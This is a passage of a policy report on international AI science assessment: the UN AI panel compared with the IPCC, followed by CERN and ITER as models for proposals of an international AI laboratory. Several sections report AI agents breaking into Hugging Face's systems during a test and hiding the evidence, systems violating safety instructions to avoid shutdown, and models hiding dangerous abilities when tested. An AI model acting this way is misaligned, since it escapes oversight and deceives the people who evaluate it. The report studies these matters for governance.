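The members had to settle these matters themselves because governments had not. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and so adopted a vague resolution. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more influence over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

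### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The resolution requires one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so Bengio co-chaired the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, who need not endorse every point. This lets a panel of 40 finish quickly, because one unconvinced member cannot stop a finding. But it also prevents readers from knowing how many members doubted a particular claim. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, and a later report could do this better by recording dissent on individual findings, as the Irish representative did in 2024.

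The subjects range from farming and schools to cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents. The panel found that developers' safeguards were not keeping pace with what their systems could do. It acknowledged that it could not say with confidence whether AI's effects on particular tasks would raise productivity across whole economies, how AI would change employment, or how well existing rules for AI work.

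Governments were due to discuss the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution included no procedure for them to endorse or reject it there. The dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, but they do not have to consult governments on "common understandings" until the second dialogue. That meeting is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel's next report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as the first comprehensive one, is due then.

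The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such agents under control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Secretary-General strongly supported the brief and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

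Whether the panel can continue this work depends partly on money. The resolution provides for UN staff support only from existing resources and encourages voluntary donations, which must be public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the first report. Members are unpaid, and *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that experts in poorer countries may have little time for such work. The General Assembly may reconsider the arrangement in the session that begins in September 2027.

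### Compared with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists whom the panel's elected bureaus choose (234 for the 2021 physical science report) | The chair and about 100 experts | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves | Governments, by consensus | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| What governments do | Agree the outline, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
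| What evidence counts | Mainly research that journals have accepted by a cut-off date | Published sources, some without peer review | Existing research, including preprints and company documents |
| How long it takes | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with thematic briefs |

The AI bodies work faster than the IPCC mainly because they have fewer rounds of review. The IPCC's 2021 report went through three rounds of comments and drew on far more research than the UN panel's preliminary report, which has 386 references. The UN panel planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publishing that report. The shorter process let it use much more recent evidence, including a news article from 1 June 2026, a month before publication.

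The UN panel also gives governments less influence over the writing than the British-led International AI Safety Report does. Government-nominated advisers read drafts of that report and can publish a dissent. At the UN, governments can question the panel's co-chairs but have no formal right to comment on a draft. The UN has therefore adopted the more independent procedure, the opposite of what some of its advisers had recommended.

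### The case for two reports

In July 2024, while the United Nations was still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought together experts to discuss how to assess AI's risks. Pouget and colleagues drew on the discussion to propose two separate reports.

They begin with conflicts between the goals people have for an assessment. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but involving them takes time and may weaken the text. Many countries worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, so a broad report would interest more of them, but it would have less room for the hardest technical questions. Relying on peer-reviewed research would improve rigour but miss recent work. They conclude that no single organisation could do all of this well.

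They therefore wanted the United Nations to run a process like the IPCC's, using its main advantage, which is that almost every state is a member. Scientists and government officials would produce broad reports together over several years. Independent scientists would separately publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse the questions in that report but not the answers. The UN report could then use the independent report's technical work, and the link to the UN would give the independent report more political weight.

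The independent report also needed a permanent host, and every candidate had drawbacks. The network of AI safety institutes had technical expertise but included only a few friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had long produced annual reports, but its 38 members were also mostly rich and did not include China. The International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, had fewer political ties but often received money one project at a time. The report still has no permanent host, and Britain's AI Security Institute again provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition.

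Pouget and colleagues also considered two existing alternatives to the IPCC's design. One, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), assesses research on nature. Its member governments help choose the scope of each assessment and approve the summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES sets up working groups as needed and can use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles. This flexibility would suit AI, where much important work appears outside journals. But it made the assessments less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review suggested that IPBES should do more to inform government decisions.

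The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) gives governments a smaller role. They supply data, request reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the results. The General Assembly gives the reports authority by passing resolutions that acknowledge them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and UNSCEAR has scientists from only 31 countries. UNSCEAR also avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas an AI panel cannot easily avoid economics or security.

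### What the United Nations chose instead

The UN panel resembles UNSCEAR more than the IPCC. It has the broad scope that Pouget and colleagues recommended, but it reports every year and its reports do not need government approval. The UN panel's broad report and the narrower International AI Safety Report are both annual and written by independent scientists, and there is no slower report negotiated by governments. The two are closely connected, since Bengio leads both and the UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report several times.

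Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might "dilute the content on AI risks" and still fail to win political support. The concern about dilution has not proved justified so far. Dangerous AI was only one of many subjects in the preliminary report, but the panel chose loss of control as the topic of its first brief. The concern about political support is harder to dismiss, because the country with the most computing power opposed the panel from the start.

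An IPCC-style process would probably not have solved this problem. If every government had to agree to each sentence, the United States could have stayed and blocked the findings it disliked, or left, as it has left the IPCC. Because the panel is independent, American opposition cannot delay a report, but an American official who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the work of 40 individuals.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a possible compromise, in which an advisory council would approve each report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This resembles the rule that lets parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on chemicals without unanimity. No single objector would have had a veto, but a majority could still have removed findings it found inconvenient.

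### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

One common measure of AI progress is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UN panel cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The table applies this formula to different intervals between reports.

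| Interval | Doublings, if one takes 4 months | Growth | Doublings, if one takes 7 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (the UN panel's first brief) | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 1 year (either AI report) | 3 | 8 times | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 3 years (an IPBES assessment) | 9 | 512 times | 5.1 | 35 times |
| 6 years (an IPCC cycle) | 18 | 262,144 times | 10.3 | about 1,250 times |

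At the faster rate, if a model could complete a one-hour task when a report appeared, its successors could complete an eight-hour task by the next annual edition and a 262,144-hour task, about 131 years of full-time work, after six years. Nobody could test a model on such a task, and the trend may well slow or stop long before then. The calculation is not a forecast, but it illustrates how poorly a six-year cycle suits a field that changes at anything like the recent pace, even if the slower rate is correct.

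Evidence is also already old when a report comes out. If the newest research in an annual report is three months old on publication, it will be 15 months old when the next edition replaces it. In 15 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows more than 13-fold.

The UN panel records that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, so anyone who relied on it would soon have badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

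Some findings may stay true for years, such as the concentration of computing power in two countries or the lack of any reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems. A slow report that governments had approved could still be useful on such questions. Pouget and colleagues intended to divide the work this way when they assigned advanced AI to the faster report. Short briefs suit fast-moving questions better, although Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

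### Evidence that companies hold

In 2018, atmospheric scientists could show that somebody was still releasing a banned CFC because anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. Outsiders have no comparable way to study an unreleased AI model. They can test a released model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, what its internal tests found and how customers use the product.

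The United Nations panel found that developers design most of the methods for evaluating their own systems. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without the kind of rigorous independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on "developer goodwill".

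Test results would still be hard to interpret even with better access to them. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so a high score may exaggerate what it can do. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then hide dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or without being told to. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore be falsely reassuring.

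Much of the research that companies and universities do publish has not gone through peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal accepts it. AI researchers often post papers online at once because journals are too slow. The 2024 interim report acknowledged using such work. The UN panel's references also include many unreviewed papers, along with the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Anthropic's account of one of its models. Without these sources, a panel would know little about the newest systems, but using them means relying partly on companies' descriptions of themselves.

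Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies could give trusted intermediaries their test results, usage figures and records of harm. The intermediary would remove names and trade secrets, combine data from several companies and pass the results to scientists. Governments could encourage this by requiring reports or by offering "safe harbour", legal protection for companies that share information honestly. Public agencies and non-profit industry groups have acted as intermediaries in other fields. One participant in the 2024 workshop said some companies were interested.

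The intermediary would still depend on what companies gave it. A company has reason to withhold results that might help a competitor or support a lawsuit, and safe harbour removes only some of the legal risk. Combining and anonymising the data also makes it harder to check. If scientists see only an average across five companies, they cannot tell whether one of them has a serious problem.

Choosing an intermediary is also difficult. AI safety institutes have the expertise and already know the companies. But they are government bodies, so American and Chinese companies may not trust an institute from the other country with their secrets. Companies may also be more guarded with a body that regulates them, such as the European Union's AI Office.

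Independent evaluators could partly avoid this problem by examining models directly. The UN panel notes that one promising method is to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer grants them much deeper access. Incident databases, such as those the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain, need less cooperation but record only harm that has already happened.

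### Proof that comes too late

Governments face what both assessments call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is clear, they may choose the wrong policy or needlessly prevent benefits, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first.

The events of July 2026 show how short the warning can be. On 1 July the UN panel reported that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Later that month OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reported that the panel's brief described agents that had pursued a goal their developers had not set and had gone to extreme lengths to hide the evidence. A minister who doubted that the laboratory findings applied to the real world would have had convincing evidence only after the agents had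 broken into another company's systems.

Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which findings would require a response. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control. The Secretary-General drew attention to the declaration's call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

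Some developers already restrict the release of models that exceed certain thresholds. The UN panel points out that these companies set the thresholds themselves and that no outside body verifies the results. An international threshold would need tests that a model cannot pass or fail on purpose, and evaluators with enough access to run them before release.

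## How CERN and ITER run shared laboratories

Shared laboratories produce new research, whereas the IPCC and the AI panels review existing research. Governments fund these laboratories jointly, usually because the research needs a machine that none of them wants to buy alone. CERN has run such machines since the 1950s and has built a series of leading accelerators. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is politically more ambitious because its members include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. It now plans to start research 18 years after its original date.

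### Why European states founded CERN

An accelerator drives particles to high energies and smashes them into a target or each other so that physicists can study what comes out. After the Second World War, the United States was building the most powerful accelerators, and many European physicists had moved there. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. According to CERN's *Origins*, the laboratory's early supporters wanted to unite Europe's scientists and share the rising cost of equipment. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* adds that they wanted to stop the brain drain to America. Twelve states signed the founding convention in 1953, including France, West Germany and Yugoslavia.

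Carlos Moedas, a former EU research commissioner, has described CERN's founding as the birth of modern science diplomacy in Europe, when science brought recent enemies together. A historian of science calls that story a "foundational myth" in Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025). Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto show in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that the politics were rougher than the story suggests. The American physicist Isidor Rabi, who promoted the laboratory at UNESCO in 1950, had also endorsed a report on using science to advance American aims, which included containing communism in Europe. French communist newspapers accused CERN of putting European talent at the service of the United States, and opponents in Geneva tried to stop the laboratory with a referendum, which failed.

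The founders therefore did not need to agree on CERN's purpose, and one government could join for the accelerator while another joined for European unity. But they needed a reason to pay, because a discovery is a single-best-effort good that benefits everyone, members or not, once somebody publishes it. Members paid for things that outsiders could not get from a journal, such as time on the machine, training for young physicists and a say in what to build next.

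### The convention's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules support each other, because if CERN did secret work, each member would have to worry about which of the others was learning from it. However, a member does not have to share its own information if it thinks that doing so would harm its security.

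Each CERN member state has one vote in the Council, which sets policy and adopts the budget, but contributions depend on national income, averaged over the latest three years with available statistics. The Council can cap a rich member's share and reduce a poor one's. According to CERN, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions in 2026, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia less than 0.2%.

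A budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, or 17 if all 25 vote. The 17 smallest contributors pay 23% of the total, so in theory they could impose a budget on the eight states that pay the other 77%. The Finance Committee, which advises the Council, gives some protection against this. The cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows that the committee could recommend the report only with a majority of members who also paid at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain and France pay 48.5% between them, so under that rule they could block a recommendation with almost any fourth member.

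Other rules protect members from having to pay for partners who drop out. The convention could take effect only after ratification by seven states, including Switzerland as the host, that together accounted for at least 75% of the contributions. Members may choose which programmes to join, but the Council can set a minimum period of participation. After the convention's first seven years, a member could give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 but returned in 1983. A state that joins late must help pay for what the others have already built, so it has less reason to wait.

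The convention also forbids the director-general and staff from taking instructions from any government. Governments control the money and the programme but are not supposed to manage the scientists.

### Who pays and who does the experiments

CERN's 25 members are contributing 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026. In 2025, members supplied about 85% of its total revenue of 1,438 million francs. Associate members, which have fewer rights, are adding about 44 million francs in 2026. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 11 associates, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and Ukraine. The United States and Japan are not members but have observer status for the Large Hadron Collider.

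CERN spends much of its budget on accelerators and covers only part of the cost of the experiments. Groups of universities and institutes use money from their national funding agencies to design and build the detectors that record the collisions, and then run them. More than 600 institutes use CERN's facilities. At the end of 2025, 3,677 doctoral students were working on its experiments, whereas CERN hosted only 441 doctoral, technical and administrative students during the year.

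This division of labour helped to solve the brain drain that worried CERN's founders. A physicist can work on the world's most powerful accelerator while employed by a university in Lisbon or Warsaw, so the laboratory strengthens physics in the member states instead of drawing physicists away from their universities. The arrangement also lets non-member countries take part in an experiment without a vote on CERN's budget.

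Members still watch what they get back for their contributions. CERN tracks countries whose firms win few contracts relative to what the country pays, and in 2025 it aimed to cut the number of "very poorly balanced" countries from six to three. But CERN does most of the buying itself, so it can choose a supplier and hold that supplier to a contract.

### Working with the Soviet Union

In 1955, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva informally proposed joining CERN. CERN, which had decided not to admit new members for at least two years, turned them down. The Soviet Union then founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, with ten other socialist states. Hof and colleagues found that Soviet officials intended from the start to exchange data and staff with CERN. The exchange began in 1960, when three physicists from Dubna came to Geneva for six months.

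In 1967, the Soviet Union was building an accelerator near the town of Serpukhov that was much larger than any at CERN. On 4 July, CERN and the Soviet atomic energy committee agreed to work on it together. CERN would supply a system for extracting the beam from the ring and a separator for picking out particular kinds of particle. That October the accelerator reached a record 76 billion electronvolts, according to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003). CERN's largest reached 28 billion.

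Western European physicists gained access to the world's highest-energy accelerator, at Serpukhov in the Soviet Union, more than four years before the United States surpassed it. A joint team soon found that positively charged kaons, which are short-lived particles, became more likely to interact with protons as their energy rose. Later experiments at CERN and in the United States found the same for all hadrons, the class of particles that includes protons. Soviet physicists gained advanced instruments and learned to use them. Bernard Gregory, CERN's director-general, argued in 1970 that they had to come to Geneva because they could not learn to operate the equipment from a distance. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) reported that Western and Soviet scientists had never before worked on the same instrument with both sides supplying apparatus.

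The project also had a political benefit, since it helped CERN show that it was independent of Washington. An Italian member of CERN's science policy committee described the project as "of a political rather than scientific nature".

Some of the equipment for Serpukhov had military uses, although the physics had no obvious one. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and 22 of the commercial components came from six countries, so CERN had to seek permission from each government. The European governments agreed, and Swiss officials interpreted their rules generously, but the United States blocked a laser and similar items, so the Soviet laboratory had to find replacements. Military uses of the equipment can therefore obstruct joint research even if the results are harmless.

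By 1975 CERN was building an accelerator far more powerful than the Soviet one at Serpukhov, and it now asked the Soviet Union for money and equipment in return for access. Physicists also spent decades discussing a "world accelerator" that the rival powers would own together, but governments never built it. CERN and the Soviet Union exchanged people and equipment under agreements that either side could decline to renew, and neither depended on the other to finish a machine. CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse in 2024.

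### How ITER divides the work

ITER's members depend on each other. The project grew out of a November 1985 meeting in Geneva, where Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to pursue fusion research together. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER will heat hydrogen to about 150 million °C and hold it with magnets in a ring-shaped chamber, a design called a tokamak. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

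The United States left the ITER project in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. In November 2006, it signed the ITER Agreement with China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. As host, the European Union took on five-elevenths of the construction cost, or about 45%. Each of the other six took on one-eleventh, or about 9%.

ITER's members make about nine-tenths of their contributions to construction in kind, by supplying components instead of cash. They agreed on a fixed credit value for each component in advance. For example, a member that spends the equivalent of 15 credits on a magnet valued at 10 still gets 10 credits and covers the difference itself. Each member has a domestic agency that hires manufacturers, usually at home. The central ITER Organization, in France, is responsible for the overall design and assembles the parts.

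Governments liked this system because the money stayed in their own economies and their companies learned to make reactor parts. The governments all wanted experience with the most valuable technologies, so they split up components that one factory could have made. European and Japanese companies made the 18 large coils that surround the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, and six of the seven members produced superconducting wire for them. South Korea and Europe divided the vessel's nine sectors, which weigh about 440 tonnes each and must fit together to within millimetres.

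ITER's members also share what they learn. If one member owns an invention that came from work on the project, the others may use it free in publicly funded fusion research. They can also get a licence for commercial fusion, on terms no worse than the owner offers anyone else. Technology that a company had before it joined the project gets more protection, because companies might otherwise have refused to take part.

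| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 states, nearly all European | China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| How they pay | Mostly cash, according to national income | Mostly components, in fixed shares |
| Who hires the main suppliers | Mostly the laboratory | Seven domestic agencies |
| What happens to results | CERN publishes them | Members share them and license inventions to each other |
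| When a member can leave | After the first seven years, with notice | After the first ten years, except for the host, and still owing its share of construction |

### Why ITER is late

In 2006, ITER's members expected to produce the first plasma in 2016 and to spend about €5 billion on construction. In 2016, they moved the first plasma to 2025. In July 2024, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, presented a plan to start research in 2034. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen needed for large amounts of fusion power, would follow in 2039. That is only four years later than the previous date of 2035, because ITER now intends to install more of the machine before switching it on.

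Barabaschi put the extra cost at about €5 billion, on top of an earlier estimate of roughly €20 billion. Nobody knows the true total, because members do not have to report what they spend on the components they supply. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, while ITER estimated about $22 billion.

The in-kind system explains part of the delay. When two components do not fit, a member has to change its design and may have to pay for the change. For years the central organisation had little cash to settle such disputes and no contracts with most of the manufacturers. An outside review in 2013 severely criticised the project's management. In 2015 a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, obtained a reserve fund to pay for design changes and a board on which he and the heads of the domestic agencies could decide together. If the members had given the central organisation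 these powers in 2006, it could have resolved many conflicts sooner.

Other causes of ITER's delays could also have affected a project run by a single government. The members signed the agreement before engineers had finished the design, and the pandemic disrupted factories and deliveries. The first vessel sectors from South Korea were too misshapen at the edges to be welded as planned, and corrosion cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator held up assembly over questions including radiation shielding.

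National projects have had similar trouble without ITER's politics. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, opened in 2009, about seven years late and at roughly three times its original budget. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a much smaller fusion device, started about nine years late. The partnership therefore can't be blamed for all of ITER's 18-year delay. It probably did more to raise the cost, by duplicating factories, and to slow the response to problems than to cause them.

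In-kind contributions do not always lead to this result. International partners are making components for the upgrade of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council*, 2025). But CERN already had a working accelerator, an experienced staff and a large cash budget when it accepted these contributions, whereas ITER had to create an organisation while its members were dividing up the work of building the machine.

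### What both laboratories needed at the start

Both projects required an expensive machine that could not usefully be divided among the countries involved. The need to share such machines still keeps CERN's members together. The first stage of its proposed next collider would cost €16 billion, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*, which is more than the members contribute in a decade at current rates. Private donors have pledged €860 million, or about 5% of the cost. The members hope to be ready to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

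CERN and ITER also pursued results with little immediate military or commercial value. Particle physics has produced useful by-products, and CERN signed 89 technology transfer agreements in 2025, but nobody can sell the discovery of a particle. Fusion power could be very profitable, but in 2006 that seemed decades away. ITER's members could promise each other licences because none of them expected to need exclusive rights soon.

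A third condition was that no private company was far ahead. No company had a reason to build CERN's accelerators. A few small fusion companies existed when the ITER members signed their agreement, but none had plans for a machine that could compete with ITER. Governments owned the leading experiments and employed most of the experts, so they could pool both without anyone else's permission.

This condition no longer holds for fusion. According to the industry association, investors had put almost $10 billion into fusion companies by mid-2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company founded in 2018, had raised close to $3 billion of that. It is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and planned to start it in 2027, seven years before ITER's planned start.

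SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. If the plasma's pressure stays in the same proportion to the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. The field at the centre of the plasma is 5.3 tesla in ITER and 12.2 in SPARC, so the theoretical gain is a factor of (12.2 / 5.3)⁴, or about 28. SPARC's designers expect a smaller gain in practice, but they could still make the ring less than a third as wide. The superconductor they use was not available in sufficient quantity when ITER's members settled on a design. New technology has therefore also weakened the first condition, by shrinking the smallest machine worth building.

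None of ITER's seven members has left because of private competition. They have already made most of the components, and leaving would not release them from their share of construction. But governments have started to put money elsewhere. Britain, which had taken part through the European Union, decided in 2023 not to rejoin and to fund a national programme instead. China is building its own compact tokamak in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027. Private competition seems less likely to destroy a shared laboratory than to prevent governments from founding one, which is a problem for proposals to build an AI laboratory on CERN's model. A group of governments starting today would find it hard to justify ITER's price and timetable. But no company has yet shown that it can build a working power plant, and SPARC, a private tokamak, may disappoint.

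The last condition is a host that the other members trust. Switzerland's neutrality made it easier for CERN to deal with Moscow, and the country was too small to dominate the laboratory. Choosing ITER's host was much harder. From 2003 to 2005, the members were split between a French site, which China and Russia supported, and a Japanese one, which the United States and South Korea preferred. Europe won by agreeing to pay the largest share and by compensating Japan, which got the right to propose the first director-general, a fifth of the staff posts for an eleventh of the cost, and new fusion facilities at home that Europe helped to fund.

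A private company does not have to negotiate any of this. It picks a site and deals with one government. In 2023 American regulators decided to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like nuclear power stations, which should make licensing easier. But other governments have no rights over the company's machine. If SPARC works, they will get its technology only on terms that the company and the American government accept, whereas ITER's members already have a treaty that entitles them to use what they build together.

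## Proposals for an international AI laboratory

Governments that depend on a few AI companies have no treaty rights like those of ITER's members. People who want to create such rights often call for a "CERN for AI". According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early call for one. He wanted an international project on CERN's scale, with generous funding for basic research and results shared globally.

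The term "international AI laboratory" now covers three very different projects. A shared research centre would give academics the computing power they lack. A joint safety laboratory would study how to prevent accidents and misuse, without trying to build more capable AI. A single multinational developer would build the most powerful systems itself, and its members would stop everyone else from doing so.

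### A shared research centre

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for years for a shared centre. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they compare Europe's dependence on American AI companies with its position after the Second World War, when its physicists were leaving for America. They want European states to found an AI centre on the terms they believe made CERN succeed. These include a treaty, stable public money, independence from industry and from any single state, one main site, visiting researchers who take what they learn home, and a council to which each member sends a scientist and a political delegate.

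The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published in early 2025. The proposed laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, for example by working out what happens inside a model, and would spend at least a quarter of its resources on such basic questions. It would also train large models, develop applications and design hardware. The founders would be the European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could join sensitive projects, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive ones.

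The centre would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The money would come from the EU, national governments and companies. At first the centre would publish its models for anyone to use. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely. The plan therefore goes well beyond providing computing power to academics. The centre should be able to build frontier models one day, but it would compete with other developers instead of replacing them.

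The two plans differ most over the centre's legal form. Hoos and Irgens want a treaty because it would protect the centre's budget from changes of government. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a treaty would take too long and prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money. CERN's founders needed more than three years to get from the first proposal to a signed convention, while EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body and a Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after it was proposed. But a quick legal start does not guarantee a working laboratory. EuroHPC struggled to hire and at one point had only 36 staff.

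### What the European Union has funded

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signalled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI" proposal, according to a Euractiv headline that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites. The Commission has since committed far less. In November 2025 it launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) had described as "a virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'".

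The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). That is about a thousandth of the €100 billion proposal. InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025) reported that €75 million would pay for research and doctoral networks and €3 million for connecting researchers across Europe. Horizon Europe is to contribute another €600 million for time on "gigafactories", the very large AI computing centres the EU wants to build. The Commission also aims to raise annual AI spending across all of Horizon Europe to more than €3 billion.

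RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to join the project's advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission plans to expand RAISE under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*.

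In October 2026, the Commission asked companies and foundations to add their own contributions. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral among the first to pledge. Google offered access to its scientific models and $3 million in cloud credits for up to 200 researchers, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. That is $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled. The Commission will choose the researchers, but Google will own the computers and the models.

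In October 2026, CERN itself agreed with a private company, Mistral, to build an AI model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reported that the partners gave no budget or timetable.

Hoos and Irgens say that none of the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN. RAISE has no treaty, no site of its own and no guaranteed long-term budget, so it lacks most of the features on their list. In its *RAISE the bar submission*, however, the think tank argues that RAISE could become the research hub of the centre it proposes. For now, RAISE is a grant programme that also provides some computing time. It may help scientists use AI, but it gives European governments little control over how companies develop the technology.

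### A laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) distinguishes an "AI Safety Project", which would only conduct or support safety research, from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it. Many later proposals blur this distinction. The Safety Project would study dangerous capabilities, ways to train models to behave less riskily, and procedures for releasing them safely. The Collaborative could buy access from companies on behalf of poorer countries, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates with drug manufacturers.

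A safety laboratory modelled on CERN or ITER would let governments share costs and let leading AI nations exchange findings securely, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). But companies might then do less safety research of their own, and the laboratory might spread technology with military uses. To address these risks, the paper proposes joint appointments for company researchers, restricted membership and strict information security.

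Ho and colleagues name access to models and the diversion of talent as the Safety Project's two main difficulties. Safety researchers were scarce in 2023, so the laboratory might have hired them away from the developers who most needed them. Joint appointments would help with that problem but would not solve the problem of access, because companies own the most capable models and have reason not to share them with a laboratory that employs many foreign scientists. Without those models, the laboratory could study only weaker ones, and its results might not apply to the systems that worry governments most.

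### A single developer

Other proposals would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the joint control of several governments. AGI has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at most kinds of work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that countries could share the cost of the computers in a joint project, and that one project might be easier to keep safe and secure than many.

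Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the strictest of these proposals. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to take part.

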